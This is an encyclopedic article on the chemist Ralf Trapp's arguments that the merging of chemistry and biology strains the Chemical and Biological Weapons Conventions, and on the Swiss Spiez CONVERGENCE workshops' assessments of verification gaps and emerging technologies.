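# Ralf Trapp and the Spiez CONVERGENCE workshops on the merging of chemistry and biology in arms control

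## Ralf Trapp and the two treaties he writes about

Ralf Trapp is a chemist and toxicologist who has worked on chemical and biological disarmament since the early 1980s. He first advised diplomats negotiating the ban on chemical weapons, then joined the staff of the body that carries out the ban, and has been an independent consultant since 2006. He writes about the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, which bans biological and toxin weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993, which bans chemical weapons. Since at least 2008 he has argued that chemistry and biology are growing together faster than the treaties can adapt. Specialists use the term "convergence" for this growing overlap in knowledge, methods and production. It is the subject of Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference series that began in 2014.

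### Career and publications

Trapp started in chemical toxicology, the study of how chemicals harm living things. He worked at the Academy of Sciences of the German Democratic Republic (GDR) from 1978 to 1990. According to FPRI's *Ralf Trapp*, a profile on a US think tank's website, he was also a guest researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) from 1985 to 1987, and he spent 1991 to 1992 at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs. Alongside these posts, he advised the GDR's delegation, and later Germany's, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where states negotiated the CWC. The publisher's note to Trapp's *Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) dates this work from 1982.

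According to his biographies, he joined the Technical Secretariat, the staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, in 1993. The CWC took effect only in 1997, so he must have spent his first years there with the provisional secretariat that prepared for the OPCW's opening. He worked on industry verification, verification policy, relations with governments and strategic planning. From 1998 to 2006 he was secretary of the Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the OPCW's Director-General on advances in science and technology that could affect the treaty. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Daoudi, Hart and colleagues, 2012), a SIPRI report that Trapp co-wrote, describes him as a main contributor to the First and Second Review Conferences, at which the treaty's members review how it is working. The second met in April 2008, after he had left the staff.

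He has worked as a consultant for the OPCW, the United Nations, the European Commission and the International Committee of the Red Cross. He was also legal coordinator of the European Union's first Joint Action in support of the BWC, so he knows both treaties from practice, though he knows the CWC much better. In December 2015 he submitted a report to the Director-General on the lessons of the OPCW's mission in Syria. The specialist website The Trench lists the report in *Chemical weapons in Syria*, its list of official documents.

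Trapp's books cover the CWC from its drafting into its implementation. The 1993 volume analyses trial inspections in chemical plants, which tested the proposed verification system before the treaty took effect. With Walter Krutzsch he then wrote the 543-page *A Commentary on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994). Their *Verification practice under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1999) goes through the inspection rules paragraph by paragraph and draws on the OPCW's first experience of applying them. Eric Myjer joined them for *The Chemical Weapons Convention: A Commentary*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014. According to the publisher's abstract, reprinted in International Law Reporter's *Krutzsch, Myjer, & Trapp* (2014), the book explains the treaty article by article and discusses how to adapt it to new science. The commentary's contents list shows that Trapp alone wrote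 the chapters on the rules for inspecting industry.

Lawyers use these books. In *Dr Ralf Trapp Joins ACL* (2014), a post welcoming him as a contributor to the legal blog Arms Control Law, the blog's author reports having "relied heavily" on the earlier commentaries for a 2009 book. A welcome notice is bound to be kind, but the remark fits Trapp's other commissions, which include the CWC chapter in the *Research handbook on international arms control law*.

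### What each treaty bans, and who checks

The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons, and it now has 189 states parties, while four more states have signed but not ratified it, according to a background document by the Biological Weapons Convention Implementation Support Unit (2026). Article I commits each member never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A toxin is a poison produced by a living organism. The article also covers weapons and equipment for delivering such agents. It does not mention use, but the Support Unit describes the treaty as effectively prohibiting that too.

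The CWC opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. It has 193 members, according to OPCW's *Working together for a world free of chemical weapons*. The treaty's first article expressly bans the use of chemical weapons, along with their development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, retention and transfer. It also forbids military preparations to use them and helping others break the ban. Members must destroy the chemical weapons they have.

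The treaties differ most in verification. Under the CWC, governments send the OPCW yearly declarations about certain kinds of chemical plants, and OPCW inspectors visit some of those plants to check the declarations. The BWC has no inspectors and no equivalent of the OPCW. A member that suspects another of a breach can consult it, alone or together with other members, or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, according to the United Nations' (2024) summary of the treaty's articles.

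Part of the explanation is political. BWC members spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added a verification system to the treaty, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the US administration refused to complete them. In *Advances in Science and Technology and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, his 2008 article for the Arms Control Association, Trapp cites this failure as a warning to anyone who hopes to extend CWC inspections further into biology. There is also a technical difficulty, because the CWC's routine inspections depend heavily on how much of a chemical a plant handles. Quantity is a poor guide in biology, where a small culture can grow into a large one.

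The members are still pursuing the question. A working group on strengthening the BWC has compliance within its remit, and in March 2025 the UN Secretary-General called on it to speed up, according to Global Issues' *Biological weapons ‘must not only be unthinkable but also impossible’* (2025).

### The general purpose criterion

The CWC treats every toxic chemical, and every precursor used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Arms control specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion, and because of it the ban does not depend on a list of forbidden chemicals. The treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill people or animals, incapacitate them temporarily or harm them permanently through its action on life processes.

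There are four kinds of permitted purpose, which The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* lists from the treaty:

- peaceful purposes, such as industry, agriculture, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

Chlorine is the simplest case. The world produces, trades and consumes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year. Disinfecting drinking water is a peaceful purpose, so a waterworks may lawfully keep as much chlorine as it needs for that. If soldiers release the same gas to kill people, it is a chemical weapon. The Trench discussed chlorine's legal status in 2018, while the OPCW was investigating the use of chlorine in an attack on the Syrian town of Douma.

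Under the test of type and quantity, a government cannot justify holding a chemical merely by stating a permitted purpose. A state that said it needed a highly toxic chemical for medical research, but stored far more than any research could use, would fail the test. Article I of the BWC contains much the same test, covering types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Both bans therefore cover a new poison from the day it is discovered, without an amendment.

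### The schedules and the other plants

Inspectors cannot visit every place that holds a toxic chemical, so they use the CWC's three schedules to decide where to look first. The schedules group selected chemicals by the risk they pose to the treaty and by how much legitimate industry needs them. The *Annex on Chemicals* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site lists the criteria. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have a history as weapons, or a high potential for such use, and little or no peaceful application, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that pose a risk but that industry may make on a large scale, such as phosgene, a choking gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

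A fourth category, other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), has no list of chemicals. It covers plants that make unscheduled "discrete organic chemicals", roughly the carbon compounds that a chemist can identify by name and structure. These plants matter because of what their equipment could make. The rules single out compounds that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements that also occur in well-known warfare agents.

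The yearly thresholds below come from the Schedule 2 and OCPF rules, in separate parts of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site; the Schedule 3 text posted online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS); and the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for firms that expect an inspection.

| Category | Governments declare a site above | The OPCW can routinely inspect above |
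|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Separate, stricter rules; production only in small volumes | No tonnage threshold: any declared production facility |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| OCPFs | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes in total, or 200 tonnes of one such chemical |

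The Schedule 2 figures count what a plant produces, processes or consumes, while the Schedule 3 and OCPF figures count only production. Governments declare plants that fall between the figures in the two columns, but inspectors do not routinely visit them. One example is a site whose only relevant product is 150 tonnes a year of a phosphorus compound.

Inspections are also lighter further down the table. A Schedule 2 inspection may last up to 96 hours and an OCPF inspection up to 24 hours. The OPCW must announce an OCPF inspection at least 120 hours before its team arrives. The treaty limits the combined number of Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections a country can receive each year to three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites in those two categories, or to 20 if that is lower. A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive at most eight. Daoudi and colleagues report that inspectors had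 visited about a quarter of all OCPFs by 2012. They also give the Technical Secretariat's estimate that roughly one in ten of these plants posed a relatively high risk, because their equipment was flexible or their processes resembled those of old weapons programmes.

The schedules are not a list of banned substances. According to the treaty text in OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Chlorine is not on any schedule but is still a chemical weapon when someone uses it as one, and companies lawfully make Schedule 3 chemicals by the thousand tonnes. The title page of OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records that states changed Schedule 1 with effect from 7 June 2020. Any agent added that day was already just as illegal as a weapon. The distinction still causes trouble in practice. The Trench observes that Russia tends to stress the schedules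 over the general purpose criterion, and that this shapes its position on chlorine.

A CWC member that has suspicions about a chemical or site outside the routine system can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, at 12 hours' notice. According to the UK government's guide, no state had ever requested one. In practice, the ban covers much more than the OPCW's regular checks on industry, which are limited by the schedules and tonnage thresholds.

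### Why toxins fall under both treaties

The two treaties overlap by design on toxins. The BWC names toxins and covers them "whatever their origin or method of production". The CWC covers them as toxic chemicals, also regardless of origin or method of production. A synthetic toxin therefore has the same legal status as the same toxin extracted from a plant. This matters because, as OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, laboratories can synthesise many toxins without harvesting the organisms that make them in nature.

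Schedule 1 of the CWC names only two toxins: ricin, which comes from castor beans, and saxitoxin, which cyanobacteria produce. A facility that makes either of them comes under the treaty's strictest controls. Both treaties' prohibitions apply in full to every other toxin, but the BWC has no inspectors, and CWC inspectors look for scheduled chemicals on their routine inspections. Two separate treaties, only one of them with inspectors, work best when officials can tell a chemical activity from a biological one, and the merging of the two sciences makes that steadily harder.

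## Trapp's argument that convergence opens gaps in the treaties

Trapp set out his argument most directly in an article for the Arms Control Association in March 2008, a month before the CWC's Second Review Conference. He worried about how governments and inspectors apply the bans, using lists, thresholds and routines that suit an older chemical industry. He did not claim that new science had made the bans themselves obsolete.

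### What is converging

Chemists and biologists increasingly draw on the same knowledge. A BWC working paper cited by Bertha (2023) describes this convergence as a way of working that combines the theories and experimental methods of several disciplines. An OPCW working group of scientists began studying the subject in 2011. Its report, *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014), traced much of the change to enabling technologies such as DNA synthesis, computing and laboratory robots, which speed up work in both fields.

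The two fields also share production methods. Manufacturers use living cells and enzymes to make chemicals, while chemists synthesise DNA and peptides (short chains of amino acids) that once came only from living things. Some products need both methods, such as the malaria drug artemisinin, which chemists make from an intermediate produced by engineered microbes. The working group cited a trade estimate that biological processes would account for about 10 per cent of chemical production by 2020.

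Finally, the treaties overlap in what they cover. The Royal Society's *The Chemical Weapons Convention and convergent trends in science and technology* (2013), a seminar report, describes a spectrum of threats with nerve agents at one end and bacteria and viruses at the other. Toxins and bioregulators lie in the middle, where both treaties apply. A bioregulator is a substance the body makes to control its functions, such as a hormone. *Lost in the Gap* (Crowley and Dando, 2023) quotes the weapons scholar Julian Perry Robinson's warning that the overlap could become "a gulf into which things disappear". He feared that officials working on each treaty would leave the middle of the spectrum to those working on the other.

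*The Future of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a SIPRI policy paper that Trapp co-wrote (Daoudi, Hart and colleagues, 2013), argues that, of these developments, shared production methods matter most to inspectors. It argues that advances in basic science usually have no immediate effect on inspections because activity in large plants matters more than work at the laboratory bench. It adds that discoveries now reach industry much sooner than they used to.

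The merging of the sciences does not mean that the treaties should merge too. According to the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Technological convergence* (2013), a summary of a seminar in Paris that February, scientists cannot settle that question. Trapp spoke at the seminar about the effects of convergence on the CWC. The summary is not evidence of what he thinks, because it gives the rapporteur's own interpretation and the Chatham House Rule barred attributing remarks to speakers.

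### The four premises of the 2008 article

Trapp had just co-written *Impact of Scientific Developments on the Chemical Weapons Convention (IUPAC Technical Report)* (Balali-Mood, Steyn and colleagues, 2008), the report of a 2007 workshop in Zagreb on science and the CWC. His article draws on that work and similar studies, and its argument has four premises.

Trapp begins with the discovery of new compounds. Automated laboratories can make and screen vast numbers of them, and biologists understand far better than before how they act on the body. Drug and pesticide companies want these advances, but the same methods could also identify substances with potential as weapons.

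Trapp's next premise is that a legitimate chemical plant could serve as a standby weapons plant, because many chemical companies use multipurpose equipment and can change products at short notice. He also points to microreactors, small devices in which chemicals react as they flow through narrow channels. They are safer than large vessels and create less waste. A weapons plant that used them would have less need for the heavy ventilation and tall stacks that outsiders might notice.

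The third premise is that the path from discovery to weapon is getting shorter, particularly in its early stages. The article gives no figures for this, but Trapp gave a rough one in his chapter for the EU Institute for Security Studies' *The future of the CWC in the post-destruction phase*, written before the Third Review Conference of April 2013. He wrote that new biologically active compounds had once taken around a hundred years to get from basic research to the market, and now took less than ten.

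His last premise is that the ability to detect a secret programme has not kept pace. The evidence is again in the later chapter. CWC members had limited the inspectors' official database for identifying chemicals to scheduled ones, and inspectors could consult a commercial database only if the inspected state agreed. They could in principle send samples to outside laboratories, but had done so only in tests. Inspectors who knew what a weapons plant looked like were also leaving, because the OPCW limits how long its staff may serve.

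Trapp concludes that a state could prepare while staying close to the rules, then break out of them quickly. But he notes that any army that wanted a new chemical weapon would still have to produce the agent on an industrial scale, keep it stable in storage, spread it effectively and protect its own troops. Terrorists could ignore most of these requirements, but he thinks the threat they pose depends more on access to existing poisons than on new discoveries.

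These concessions limit what the argument can show. Faster discovery shortens only part of the route to a weapon, and Trapp names no state that had used the new methods to build one. The factory premise was also partly a forecast, since he wrote in 2013 that microreactors were not yet widely used in industrial production. The last premise is better supported because it rests on rules and practices that anyone could check.

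### New compounds and the schedules

Trapp sees a dilemma in adding dangerous new compounds to the CWC's schedules. Schedule 1's restrictions are so tight that listing a useful compound there would severely hamper medicine or research. In Schedules 2 and 3, the thresholds for declaration and inspection are so high that many new compounds would "simply fall through the net".

In 2013 he noted an exception, a part of Schedule 2 for highly toxic chemicals that industry needs in larger amounts than Schedule 1 permits. To add a chemical, states would have to agree that it was as risky as the few already listed there, and Trapp doubted they would agree if it had no history as a weapon.

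Politics has further slowed changes to the schedules. When Trapp wrote his chapter, no state had proposed listing the Novichoks, a family of nerve agents developed by the Soviet Union, even though information about them had been public for years. States listed them in the 2020 change to Schedule 1, after attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018.

The general purpose criterion already makes any new agent illegal as a weapon. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board made this point in 2012, when it called the criterion a safeguard against all candidate agents. Trapp agrees about the law but sees a practical problem. Declarations for OCPFs, the plants outside the schedules, do not name the chemical that triggered them, and nobody tracks where it goes. If inspectors found an unscheduled chemical that looked dangerous, they would therefore have little basis for deciding whether the plant's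 purpose was lawful.

### Inspecting the other plants

Trapp's preferred alternative in 2008 was to inspect OCPFs more often and more thoroughly. He wanted the OPCW to have more information about these plants, a better way to choose which to visit, inspectors who could judge what a plant was capable of making, and the right to take samples.

Some developing countries objected to shifting attention to OCPFs because chemical production was moving to Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, and those regions would face more inspections. These governments saw the proposals as an attempt to control their use of chemical technology and to make them carry the burden of verification. Trapp reports the objection without endorsing it. Better inspection techniques would not resolve the dispute, because it is about fairness.

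More inspections would also leave the thresholds unchanged. Trapp's 2013 chapter explains their origin. In the 1970s, negotiators worried about several thousand tonnes of agent, enough to affect the military balance between East and West. After the use of chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq war, they turned to smaller state programmes of 50 to several hundred tonnes, and the thresholds of 30 to 200 tonnes reflect that thinking. Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments have worried about far smaller amounts too, down to kilograms or less for some agents. The Royal Society seminar report urged members to reconsider the OCPF thresholds for this reason.

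Lower thresholds would bring in very different sites, similar to those a BWC inspection system would have to cover. Trapp expects companies and governments to resist on the same grounds they used against BWC inspections: trade secrets, cost, doubts that inspectors could verify anything useful, and doubts that the sites are relevant at all. In 2008 he had already pointed to the fate of the BWC protocol and warned that a review conference that aimed too high might "set itself up for failure". This is probably the most serious objection to his programme, and his only answers are gradual change, stronger national laws and self-regulation by scientists and industry.

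### Biological production and toxins

Jonathan Tucker, an American arms control analyst, described a more specific gap. According to Tucker (2010), in *The convergence of biology and chemistry*, routine CWC inspections do not cover production by biological processes, or the chemical synthesis of most natural toxins. He made three proposals:

- a panel of experts should study whether biotechnology could make classical chemical warfare agents at a reasonable cost
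- members should raise the number of industry inspections that each country can receive in a year
- routine verification should extend to natural peptides and related molecules, however a plant makes them

Part of the problem is that the treaty's OCPF rules apply to chemicals "produced by synthesis", and governments disagree about whether that includes chemicals made by living cells. Daoudi and colleagues reported in 2013 that members were not declaring biological processes, and that inspectors had never visited a purely biochemical plant. A year later, the OPCW working group found that practice varied from country to country. It recommended that "produced by synthesis" cover any process designed to form a chemical substance, which the Scientific Advisory Board had already endorsed. Taken literally, that would include breweries and biofuel plants, so the group suggested that exemptions might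 be justified.

The same group was less alarmed than Tucker about the danger. It saw no advantage in using biology to make classical nerve or blister agents, which largely answers his first question. It cited his article for the concern about peptides but judged that "some commentators" might have overstated their potential as incapacitating weapons. Most natural peptides break down quickly in the body and are hard to deliver. The group rated the threat from chemical synthesis of toxins and bioregulators as low at the time. It acknowledged, however, that making enough is less of an obstacle with the most poisonous toxins, and it advised the OPCW to build its own expertise.

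The gap in inspection existed in 2014, but the experts who looked at it most closely did not think anyone was likely to exploit it soon. They based that judgement on the cost and difficulty of the methods then available, and recommended regular reviews.

### The law-enforcement exemption

Governments have traditionally read the CWC's exemption for law enforcement as allowing police to use riot control agents such as tear gas, whose effects wear off soon after exposure ends. Some states read it more broadly. In his article, Trapp mentions governments that consider the use of lethal chemicals for capital punishment consistent with the treaty. According to the Royal Society report, the British government told Parliament in 1992 that only riot control agents were allowed, but a 2009 statement suggested that other incapacitating chemicals might be too.

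The wider reading worried Trapp because a state could develop a new incapacitating agent openly. If inspectors found it in development, production or storage, the government could say it was for the police. He also rejected the idea that such weapons can be reliably non-lethal, because the effect of any toxic chemical depends on the dose, the people exposed and how it spreads.

Russian security forces had already shown the danger in October 2002, when they released an aerosolised drug that acts on the central nervous system into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 900 people. The drug killed more than 120 of the hostages.

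In 2008 Trapp wanted the review conference to start a discussion, but he thought it might be too early to require states to declare such chemicals to the OPCW. Progress was slow. By 2012 the Scientific Advisory Board considered the technical side exhausted, which left a political decision. CWC members made one in 2021, when they adopted an "understanding" that the treaty does not allow police to use aerosolised chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The United States rejected such weapons in 2013 and again in 2021. Russia disputes the understanding's legitimacy, as Crowley and Dando report, and maintains that the CWC does not regulate this use. States have done more to narrow this gap than any other in Trapp's article, at least formally.

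### Who follows the science for the BWC

The BWC has no counterpart to the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. Its members have reviewed new research largely through papers from individual governments. The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique summary criticises most of these reviews for describing general trends instead of the issues that matter most to the treaty. Participants in Paris suggested a regular report by member states or a UN expert group, and a system of peer review.

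This weakness makes the overlap between the treaties harder to manage. If the OPCW's scientists identify a worrying development in the middle of the spectrum, they have no permanent counterpart on the biological side to take it up. The working group on convergence included experts from both communities, but it was temporary. In 2022, BWC members set up their working group on strengthening the treaty and asked it to recommend a mechanism for reviewing science and technology. The group had not finished by March 2025.

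### One substance, three purposes

These gaps can occur together. Suppose a company develops a modified hormone that makes people drowsy, and a few kilograms a year would supply every hospital that wants it. The company could make the hormone in cells or by chemical synthesis.

Under the CWC, it would count as a toxic chemical by either route, because it can temporarily incapacitate people through its action on life processes. The BWC is less clear because it names toxins but not bioregulators. Crowley and Dando argue that both treaties cover bioregulators and their synthetic versions because a large enough dose acts as a poison, but they acknowledge long-standing ambiguities in the texts.

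If the company sells the substance as a medicine, both treaties allow it, provided that the type and quantity fit that use. Nobody has to declare the plant to the OPCW, because a few kilograms is far below the OCPF thresholds. The choice between cells and synthesis would affect the duty to declare only if output rose to hundreds of tonnes. A government would then have to declare a plant that used chemical synthesis, but might decide that one using cells was exempt.

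Suppose an interior ministry buys the product to spray into a building during a siege. This is unlawful under the 2021 understanding, but Russia reads the CWC as not regulating it. If officers injected a prisoner instead, the understanding would not settle whether that was lawful, because it covers only aerosols. The BWC has no exemption for law enforcement, so the ministry would have to argue that policing is a peaceful purpose.

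If an army acquires the substance as a weapon, both treaties forbid it, however it was made and even if the army never uses it. Yet the plant might look the same as it did when it supplied hospitals, and routine inspectors would have no reason to visit. Another government would have to become suspicious and then request a CWC challenge inspection or raise the matter under the BWC. The research that led to the substance would not have broken any rule. As Trapp notes in his 2013 chapter, the CWC bans the development of chemical weapons but not research, because in basic science hostile work is hard to separate from defensive or medical work.

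### How Trapp's view developed

Trapp kept his main argument between 2008 and 2013 but changed the emphasis. In his 2008 article, he asked which chemicals to list and how to strengthen OCPF inspections. In his 2013 chapter for the EU Institute for Security Studies, he asked what routine inspections are for once the old weapons programmes are in the past. Inspectors mostly check that declarations are accurate and that scheduled chemicals are absent. Trapp doubted that more visits of this kind would be enough in the long run, and wanted to know whether inspectors could assess the risk that a plant posed and recognise a weapons programme unlike those of the Cold War.

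He remained cautious about remedies. In their SIPRI paper, he and his co-authors thought it might be too early for firm decisions on inspecting biological production, and recommended watching how the industry developed. In his own chapter, he did not expect the 2013 review conference to settle the larger questions, but hoped it would start a longer process open to industry and outside experts as well as governments. He had already taken part in one such exchange in February 2012, when scientists and treaty specialists met in the Swiss town of Spiez to discuss developments relevant to the CWC. Trapp co-wrote the report, Smallwood, Trapp and colleagues (2013), *Impact of scientific developments on the Chemical Weapons Convention (IUPAC Technical Report)*. The first Spiez CONVERGENCE conference followed in 2014.

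## What the Spiez workshops examined and concluded

Spiez CONVERGENCE grew out of the same concern as Trapp's articles. Switzerland launched it in 2014 on the recommendation of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, according to Spiez Laboratory's annual report for 2024. Trapp has taken part in the workshops, but the conclusions are the organisers'.

### How the series works

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical hazards, runs the series with the Center for Security Studies, a policy research centre at the university ETH Zurich. The Swiss foreign and defence ministries support it. Speakers come from universities and from companies of all sizes, and the other participants include government officials who work on chemical and biological arms control. Participation is by invitation only. In 2024, 76 experts from 13 countries and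 four international organisations attended.

The organisers search new scientific publications for topics, and a committee chooses among them. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), who run the series, write in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* that they look for research that could affect the two treaties. The committee also brings back old topics. In *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2018*, a presentation of that year's results, Mogl and Schmidt (2018) argue that returning to a topic shows how mature it is and how fast it is developing.

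The workshop has been held at least six times, in 2014, 2016, 2018, 2021, 2022 and 2024. Spiez Laboratory's *Spiez CONVERGENCE*, an earlier version of the series' web page, lists a report of between 41 and 48 pages for each of the first five. A seventh was due in 2026 if the organisers kept to their two-year rhythm, but it is unclear whether they held one. The current page, Spiez Laboratory's *Spiez CONVERGENCE* (2026), dates from March and mentions no conference that year, and the laboratory's home page showed no announcement of one in mid-November. Spiez Laboratory (2024) announced the sixth almost six months ahead, so the lack of any notice is weak evidence that no seventh took place.

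Trapp was one of four session chairs in 2016, according to *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2016*, a presentation by two of the organisers (Schmidt and Mogl 2016). The others were Stefan Mogl of Spiez Laboratory, John Walker of the British Foreign Office and Mark Smith of Wilton Park, a British conference centre. Three rapporteurs from outside the laboratory also worked on the meeting. Spiez Laboratory alone is responsible for the content of the 2016 report, which does not express an official Swiss position. Trapp's role therefore shows that the organisers valued his expertise, but not that he agreed with everything they wrote. His part in the other workshops is less clear. He may have attended in 2018 and 2024, but the organisers' summaries for those years list neither chairs nor participants.

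### What an invited workshop can establish

A meeting of this kind is a good place to judge how mature a technology is, because people who run a process in industry know where it fails and arms control officials know which parts of it a treaty covers. Brackmann and colleagues also report that many participants rethought their research after considering what harm it could do.

The workshops are less useful for judging the threat. The organisers work from published science, so the discussions cannot show whether any state is using a technology in a secret programme. They also invite speakers whose research might affect the treaties, so the agenda leans towards work that looks important. The workshop summaries state conclusions without probabilities and do not record who disagreed. Most claims about the value of the series come from the people who run it.

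Governments do not have to act on the results. Mogl and Schmidt presented the 2018 workshop to diplomats at the CWC's Fourth Review Conference that November, and the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, opened the 2022 conference. The BWC has no organisation comparable to the OPCW to take up the findings.

### Chemistry making biology, biology making chemistry

In 2014 the organisers built the programme around two ideas, "chemistry making biology" and "biology making chemistry", and added a second group of topics on enabling technologies.

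DNA synthesis is an example of chemistry making biology. Manufacturers usually make DNA strands by a chemical process, and biologists use the strands as building blocks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, companies could start work on vaccines from the virus's published genetic sequence. Brackmann and colleagues warn that someone might use the same ability to cause an outbreak. But they add that this matters only once building a pathogen is easier than obtaining a natural one, or if the person wants an altered version.

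Producing fuels and chemicals from plant material is an example of biology making chemistry. According to Schmidt and Mogl, manufacturers in 2016 still relied mainly on sugar and starch, which are also foods. Processes that use lignocellulose, the woody part of plants, were moving towards industrial use. The market share of these products depended partly on oil prices, so scientific progress alone did not determine how quickly biological production would spread.

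Two years later, Mogl and Schmidt report, industry was already making complex biological molecules with engineered systems. But companies still had trouble moving from batch to continuous production, because living organisms are hard to work with in that way and each product needed its own dedicated process. So in 2018, Trapp's premise that a legitimate plant can change products at short notice fitted multipurpose chemical equipment better than continuous biological production.

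Researchers had long used natural enzymes to make complex chemicals. By 2024, new software and better protein engineering were helping them more quickly design enzymes with the properties they wanted. This widens the range of chemicals that a plant using biological processes might make, but it does not by itself solve the problems of running such a plant.

### Plants for highly potent drugs

Participants in the 2016 workshop discussed whether convergence changes what the treaties ban or only how governments and inspectors apply them. Schmidt and Mogl concluded that it might do both, but that most developments affect how the treaties are applied. Trapp had held much the same view since 2008, but he chaired a session at the workshop, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

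Their main example was the manufacture of highly potent drug ingredients, which work at very small doses. About a third of the new drugs then in development involved such manufacturing. The plants are complex, have strict safety systems, and in many respects resemble the facilities that governments must declare for Schedule 1 chemicals, the CWC's most tightly controlled group. Yet they generally make too little to reach the thresholds for declaring OCPFs, which start at 30 tonnes a year.

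This is probably the clearest gap in the regime that the workshops identified, because a plant can have very relevant equipment and still have nothing to declare. It illustrates the weakness Trapp saw in the tonnage thresholds.

The resemblance does not imply wrongdoing, because a drug company needs sealed equipment and careful air handling to protect its workers from a strong medicine, much as a weapons maker would need them for a poison. If states lowered the thresholds enough to cover these plants, they would also cover many others that pose little risk. Schmidt and Mogl do not say how many such plants exist or propose a new threshold, so the size of the gap remains unknown.

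### Hype and the record of earlier judgements

Schmidt and Mogl warned against hype in 2016 and wanted policy responses to be proportionate. They also advised reviewers to look at science and technology as a whole, as well as at individual developments. The organisers returned to several subjects, so readers can check how accurate their early judgements were.

3D printing raised concern because someone might avoid export controls by printing equipment for making weapons. In 2016 the organisers considered it an excellent tool for prototypes and repairs, but limited in weld quality and productivity. In 2018 Mogl and Schmidt examined the narrower question of who could print parts that withstand heat, steam sterilisation and highly corrosive chemicals. Only industrial systems could do so, and they needed professional operators. The organisers thought it unlikely that individuals would soon have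 such printers, though they expected the range of printable materials to grow over the next five years.

That forecast still held in 2022, when Brackmann and colleagues wrote that the technology had not developed as people first feared. At the 2024 conference, the organisers were interested in 3D printing partly for making medicines with doses tailored to individual patients.

CRISPR, a method that lets scientists change DNA more easily and precisely, was attracting attention in 2016 because the United States had put gene editing on a list of security threats. The workshop also examined gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a population by biasing inheritance. Scientists had proposed using them to fight malaria by changing or eliminating the mosquitoes that carry it. Schmidt and Mogl judged the relevance of gene drives to weapons "probably modest", but did not say the same of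 gene editing in general. They also considered gene drives a good example of how to communicate risk.

In 2018 many uses of CRISPR were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Getting the editing tools to the right cells was difficult, and they sometimes changed the wrong part of the DNA. By the end of 2023 regulators had approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease and beta thalassaemia, two inherited blood disorders. The medical part of the 2018 assessment was out of date within about five years. The approval shows how quickly a practical obstacle can be overcome, although it does not show that CRISPR has become more useful for weapons.

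In 2016, DNA origami, the folding of DNA into tiny three-dimensional structures, was basic research, and the organisers were unsure whether it belonged in the series. Two years later, scientists were testing the structures as nanocarriers, microscopic particles that deliver a drug to a chosen part of the body. Arms control specialists took notice because such particles might also carry a toxin. The structures were still unstable in the body and expensive to make. By 2024, researchers could also encode genes in them.

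The 3D printing case supports the organisers' warning about hype. DNA origami shows the risk of dismissing a subject too early. If the committee had dropped it in 2016, it would have missed the point at which the research became relevant.

### Tacit knowledge

The 2016 workshop had a separate topic on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Schmidt and Mogl concluded that people need this skill to make something that works, and that the lack of it hinders terrorists and other non-state groups. A published method is therefore only a small part of what such a group would need. But Schmidt and Mogl added that a lack of skill does not prevent a group from making crude weapons, and that the risk depends on the circumstances.

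In 2018 the organisers still considered tacit knowledge important, partly because engineers could not yet design biological systems reliably. They expected attempts by non-state groups to remain opportunistic. Such groups would also have trouble with materials, equipment, cost and spreading an agent. This fits what Trapp wrote about terrorists in 2008.

This argument applies less to states, which can hire trained staff and give them years to learn. Mogl and Schmidt asked how a government might fit new materials and methods into a weapons programme, and whether it would want weapons of mass destruction or a means of sabotage and assassination. New production sites could be smaller than those of past state programmes and use different technology. The organisers asked, but did not answer, whether the treaties' implementation systems would still work under these conditions. In 2013, Trapp had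 raised a similar question about inspectors.

### From materials to information

Mogl and Schmidt reported that between 2014 and 2018 the discussions shifted from a focus on materials and equipment towards information, automation and remote manufacturing.

3D printing brought production closer to the people who use the product. Automated chemical synthesisers and cloud laboratories, which run experiments for distant customers, could instead concentrate the work in a few places and separate scientists from their experiments.

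Both developments make it harder to control weapons technology by controlling goods. Customs officers can stop a reactor vessel at a border, but they are much less likely to stop a design file or instructions sent to a laboratory abroad. Mogl and Schmidt therefore expected access to data and other "intangible" transfers to become more important for regulation. Spiez Laboratory now lists international export control regimes alongside the two treaties in its description of the series.

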